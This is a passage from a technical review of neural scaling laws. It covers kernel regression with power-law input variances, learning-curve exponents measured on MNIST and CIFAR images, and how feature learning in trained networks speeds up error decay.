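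Raw inputs whose variances follow a power law don't always produce features that do. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, study Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions whose $j$-th variance is proportional to $j^{-\alpha_{\rm in}}$, with a total variance of 1. The kernel is a function of the inner product of two inputs, so its features are polynomials in the input coordinates. Up to constant factors, each eigenvalue is a product of input variances. For the kernel $(x\cdot x')^D$ the eigenvalues are therefore proportional to

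$$(i_1i_2\cdots i_D)^{-\alpha_{\rm in}},$$

with one eigenvalue for each choice of $D$ coordinates. The number of choices with $i_1\cdots i_D\le L$ grows as $L$ times a power of $\log L$. Up to logarithms, then, the $k$-th eigenvalue decays as $k^{-\alpha_{\rm in}}$, and for $\alpha_{\rm in}>1$ the features inherit the exponent of the inputs. The logarithms still matter in practice. For $D=2$, the slope near the thousandth eigenvalue is about 15 per cent smaller than $\alpha_{\rm in}$.

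For $\alpha_{\rm in}<1$ the spectrum is more complicated. At the extreme, $\alpha_{\rm in}=0$, there are about $d^q$ eigenvalues of size $d^{-q}$ for each polynomial degree $q$, with large gaps between degrees. The student needs about $d^q$ samples to learn the degree-$q$ part of the teacher, so the learning curve falls in steps, like the stages that Sollich found. In 100 dimensions the steps come near 100, 10,000 and a million samples. An exponent fitted between two steps can't be used to predict the next step. As $\alpha_{\rm in}$ increases from 0 the gaps close, and above $1/2$ none remain.

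Rizzi and colleagues calculate the resulting learning curves for a teacher whose coefficient for a product of coordinates $i_1,\dots,i_q$ decays as $(i_1\cdots i_q)^{-\omega}$. If $\omega$ is above $1/2$, the squared coefficients have a finite sum, so most of the signal lies in a few leading coordinates. The student then learns the degree-$q$ part from only about $d^{q(1-\alpha_{\rm in})}$ samples. For $d=100$ and $\alpha_{\rm in}=0.25$, the quadratic step moves from 10,000 samples to 1,000. If $\omega$ is below $1/2$, the steps do not move. Even for $\alpha_{\rm in}>1$, the error follows the usual power law only if the teacher's coefficients decay fast enough; otherwise the student learns each degree abruptly.

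### Signal in the order of the eigenvalues

A student learns directions roughly in decreasing order of eigenvalue. The power-law assumptions make the signal decay in the same order, so the student learns the most useful directions first.

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, works out how much the exponent can vary without this agreement. Rank the directions by their signal, so that the $j$-th largest is $j^{-\beta}$. A learner acquires $N$ directions exactly, in an order of its own, and has no error in those directions. Let $J$ be the number of directions it has acquired before the first gap in the ranking, and suppose that $J$ grows as $N^\rho$ with $0<\rho\le1$. The exponent of the error can then take any value from

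$$\rho(\beta-1)\quad\text{to}\quad\min\{\beta-1,\;\rho\beta\}.$$

The error decays most slowly when the learner is missing a fixed share of the directions just beyond the gap, because the error is then about the whole signal beyond $J$. It decays fastest when only one direction near the gap is missing. That direction alone contributes $J^{-\beta}$, and the directions beyond the $N$-th contribute at least $N^{-(\beta-1)}$. For $\beta=1.6$ and $\rho=1/4$, the exponent can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40. Wang constructed orders of acquisition that gave fitted slopes of 0.149, 0.254 and 0.397. These curves did not come from trained models, so they illustrate the range but don't show where a real learner falls in it.

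Ridge regression and gradient descent do not need the two rankings to agree perfectly. Let $T(K)$ be the total signal in the directions after the $K$-th, in decreasing order of eigenvalue. For gradient flow on unlimited data, Wang recalls a classical result that relates the time exponent to the total signal in directions with small eigenvalues. The exponent is $(\beta-1)/\alpha$ whenever $T(K)\propto K^{-(\beta-1)}$, however irregularly the signal varies between individual directions. The same substitution works in the formulas for samples and parameters, as long as $\beta$ is below the values where their exponents stop improving.

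The assumption can still fail badly. Suppose the $j$-th largest signal is $j^{-2}$ but lies along direction $j^2$, and the other directions carry no signal. The sizes alone suggest $\beta=2$ and an error that falls as $1/n$. But

$$T(K) = \sum_{j>\sqrt K}j^{-2}\approx K^{-1/2},$$

so the error falls only as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving it takes four times as many samples instead of twice as many.

Wortsman and Loureiro give a similar example with nonlinear features. When $\alpha_{\rm in}$ is below 1, learning a quadratic function of the highest-variance coordinate takes slightly more than $d^{2(1-\alpha_{\rm in})}$ samples. Learning the same function of the lowest-variance coordinate takes slightly more than $d^2$, whatever the value of $\alpha_{\rm in}$. They also simulated cubic targets in 100 dimensions with $\alpha_{\rm in}=0.9$. When the target depended only on the highest-variance coordinate,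 the error approached zero over a range of sample sizes where it levelled off for isotropic inputs. When the target depended only on the lowest-variance coordinate, power-law inputs gave no advantage.

The measurements on images described below avoid much of this problem, because they estimate $T(K)$ directly, with the directions already in eigenvalue order.

### Features that behave as if they were Gaussian

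The features of a kernel are usually neither Gaussian nor independent. For the kernel $(x\cdot x')^2$ they are products such as $x_1x_2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine several of them. The error formula can still hold when individual features aren't Gaussian, because it requires certain sums over many features to have nearly the same value for every new input.

Rizzi and colleagues prove that this happens for polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs with power-law variances. The relative difference between the formula and the true error goes to zero as $n$ and $d$ grow. Previous proofs established the required conditions only for isotropic inputs, where the kernel's natural directions are known exactly. The new theorem covers kernels and teachers of finite degree, but it still requires the raw inputs to be Gaussian.

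Bordelon and colleagues (2020) drew inputs uniformly from a sphere in 30 dimensions and trained two-layer networks with 10,000 hidden units on teachers that each contained polynomials of a single degree. The formula, applied to the kernel of an infinitely wide network, matched the average test error over 25 trials. It also matched the test error of a four-layer network with only 500 units per hidden layer. That network began to learn the quadratic teacher at around 200 samples and learned nothing of the degree-4 teacher over the range tested.

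They also tested the formula on 8,000 randomly chosen MNIST images. They treated them as the entire population and computed the eigenvalues and the teacher's weights from all 8,000 images and labels. The formula then predicted the error over the whole set for a student trained on part of it. Both kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network and a trained network followed the predicted curve. This is good evidence that the Gaussian approximation works for these images. However, the calculation used the labels of the test images, so it isn't a forecast. The error also included the training images, so it had to fall to zero when the student fit all 8,000 exactly.

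The approximation does not work for every distribution. In the task where the input density vanishes at the class boundary, the formula failed when the ridge was small. No theorem covers photographs, so the evidence for images is experimental.

### Exponents measured on images

Spigler and colleagues tested the predicted exponent on MNIST, with the digits split into odd and even, and on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes split into two groups of five. The labels were $\pm1$. They ran ridgeless regression with a Gaussian and a Laplace kernel, averaged the learning curves over 400 runs, and fitted the exponent over the final tenfold increase in sample size. To predict the exponent, they diagonalised the matrix of kernel values between images and measured how fast the signal beyond the $K$-th eigenvector decays as $K$ grows.

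| Dataset | Predicted exponent $\beta-1$ | Measured exponent | Growth in data to halve the error, predicted | Growth in data to halve the error, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36 | 0.4 | 7 times | 6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 20,000 times | 1,000 times |

The predicted and measured exponents agree fairly well, and the theory correctly predicts that CIFAR-10 is much the harder task. But when the exponent is small, being off by 0.03 has a large effect on extrapolation. Halving the test error on CIFAR-10 would take far more images than the dataset contains, so the experiment can't show whether the power law continues that far.

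The two kernels gave nearly the same exponent. The theory implies this for uniformly distributed inputs, where all sufficiently smooth translation-invariant kernels have the same waves as eigenfunctions, in the same order. Images are not uniformly distributed, and Spigler and colleagues regard the agreement as unexplained. The misclassification rates of support vector machines, which the squared-error theory does not cover, also had essentially the same exponents.

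Spigler and colleagues also explain why the measured exponents are not much smaller. In the lattice calculation, a teacher with about $q$ derivatives in $D$ dimensions gives an exponent of $2q/D$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If $D$ took these values, both teachers would need more than 150 derivatives to match the measured exponents. But the images occupy a small part of that space. Spigler and colleagues estimated effective dimensions of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10 from the distance between nearest neighbours. With these dimensions, the measured exponents require only about three derivatives for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10.

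A third test used CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with about five million images, and the task of separating animate from inanimate objects. This is the image task for which Bordelon and colleagues measured $\alpha\approx2$ and $\beta\approx1.15$ on untrained residual networks. With these values, their compute rule gives

$$E\propto C^{-(\beta-1)/(\alpha+1)} = C^{-0.05}.$$

Linearised versions of the networks, whose features stay fixed, matched this prediction closely. Halving the error would take about a million times as much computation.

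These measurements rule out an isotropic teacher for this task. Such a teacher has $\beta=\alpha$, which would give a sample exponent of 1, whereas the measured spectrum implies 0.15. In the data of Cui and colleagues, $\beta$ was close to $\alpha$ for Fashion-MNIST with a polynomial kernel, but less than half of $\alpha$ for the superconductors. In all of their examples, $\beta$ was well below $\alpha+1$, so the caps for very easy tasks don't matter there either.

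### A projection unrelated to the task

The law for parameters comes from a random projection. Its features mix all directions without regard to the teacher, and high-variance directions dominate the mixtures. Other projections can give quite different laws:

- If the projection selects the first $m$ directions, the error is the signal in the rest. The exponent is $\beta-1$ for every task, without the cap at $\alpha$ that mixing causes.
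- If it selects $m$ of the $d$ directions at random, regardless of variance, the average error is a fraction $1-m/d$ of the total signal. This is a straight line in $m$.
- If one feature happens to equal the teacher, a single parameter is enough.

The exponent is less sensitive to the strength of each direction in the mixtures. Suppose the entries of $A$ for direction $k$ have standard deviation $k^{-c}$ instead of 1. In the geometric argument for the parameter law, the random vectors then have variances proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+2c)}$. As long as $\alpha+2c>1$, the exponent becomes $\min(\beta-1,\,\alpha+2c)$, so only its cap changes, from $\alpha$ to $\alpha+2c$.

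The projection in a real network is unknown. The test by Bordelon and colleagues on linearised networks supports the exponent derived by assuming a random projection, but it cannot confirm that assumption, because selecting the leading directions would give the same exponent at $\beta=1.15$.

### Features that change during training

Bordelon and colleagues trained residual networks of several widths in the usual way for 64 passes over the data, and found that error fell substantially faster with compute than it did for the linearised networks. The kernels kept changing throughout training and their leading directions aligned with the labels, so the spectrum and signal measured before training no longer described the network.

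*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the linear model to include this effect by letting training adjust the features as well as the weights on them. The student is equivalent to a fixed random projection followed by a two-layer linear network. In that network, a trainable $m\times m$ matrix, which starts as the identity, recombines the $m$ projected features, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. The features can change only within the subspace they span at the start. Without that restriction, a student with a single feature could fit the whole teacher, and the model would have no parameter law.

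With unlimited samples and features, the weight error in direction $k$ still decays as $e^{-\lambda_k\tau}$. The difference is that $\tau$, the effective training time, now runs faster than $t$. A short heuristic calculation gives the new exponent. The two layers grow together, so late in training the learning speed is roughly proportional to the length of the student's weight vector:

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt}\propto|\hat w|, \qquad |\hat w|^2\approx\sum_{k<\tau^{1/\alpha}}w_k^2\propto\tau^{\,1-s}, \qquad s=\frac{\beta-1}{\alpha}.$$

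The second relation holds for $s<1$, that is, for $\beta<\alpha+1$. The teacher's squared weights then have an infinite sum, so the student's weights keep growing as it learns more directions, and learning keeps speeding up. Solving for $\tau$ gives $\tau\propto t^{2/(1+s)}$. The error is proportional to $\tau^{-s}$, and hence

$$E\propto t^{-2s/(1+s)} .$$

For small $s$ this nearly doubles the fixed-feature exponent $s$. For $s>1$ the student's weights approach a finite length. The learning speed then levels off, so training the features lowers the error by a constant factor but leaves the exponent at $s$. Bordelon and colleagues obtain the same exponents by approximating their mean-field equations, and simulations of the model agree with them, but none of these results has been rigorously proved.

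The exponent for $m$ remains $\beta-1$ on hard tasks, because the subspace doesn't change. The best use of a computing budget does change. Balancing the two errors gives

$$t\propto m^{(\alpha+\beta-1)/2}, \qquad E\propto C^{-2(\beta-1)/(\alpha+\beta+1)} .$$

For the CIFAR-5M values, the compute exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and halving the error takes about 15,000 times the compute instead of a million times. With a thousand times the compute, the best model has about 28 times as many features and trains for 36 times as long, compared with factors of 10 and 100 for fixed features. The calculation assumes that each step takes $m$ units of compute, although the added matrix has $m^2$ entries, so counting compute differently would change the split between features and training time.

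The first tests on nonlinear networks used a problem with known exponents. The inputs were points on a circle, and the target was a sum of waves whose $k$-th amplitude was $k^{-q}$, which gives $\beta=2q$. The networks had four layers of width 512. With the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the initial kernel has $\alpha=2$. Raising the activation to the power $r$ gives $\alpha=2r$. For $q=1$, training the features is predicted to raise the time exponent from $1/2$ to $2/3$ with ReLU, and from $1/4$ to $2/5$ with squared ReLU. The observed slopes matched the new formula across several targets and activations. On tasks with $s>1$, training the features did not improve the exponent, as predicted.

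For images, Bordelon and colleagues used CIFAR-5M and a million digits generated by a model trained on MNIST, which let them train for a long time without repeating samples.

| Dataset | Time exponent, fixed features | Time exponent, learned features | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1M | 0.30 | 0.46 | followed the new exponent |
| CIFAR-5M | 0.075 | 0.14 | followed it at first, then improved faster |

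They also trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next word of web text. Its loss initially fell with roughly twice the exponent of a nearly linearised version. The theory assumes squared error, but the transformer used a different loss, so this result is only suggestive.

The extended model does not account for the late improvement on CIFAR-5M. It can only recombine its initial features, while a nonlinear network can create features outside their span. Bordelon and colleagues suggest relaxing this restriction in future models.

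Even so, the kernel at initialisation may be useful for comparing architectures. The new exponent increases with $s$, so the model predicts that if one architecture has a better exponent than another when their features are fixed, it will also have a better one when the features can change. Bordelon and colleagues propose using this for a quick first search over architectures, but say the prediction needs more testing.
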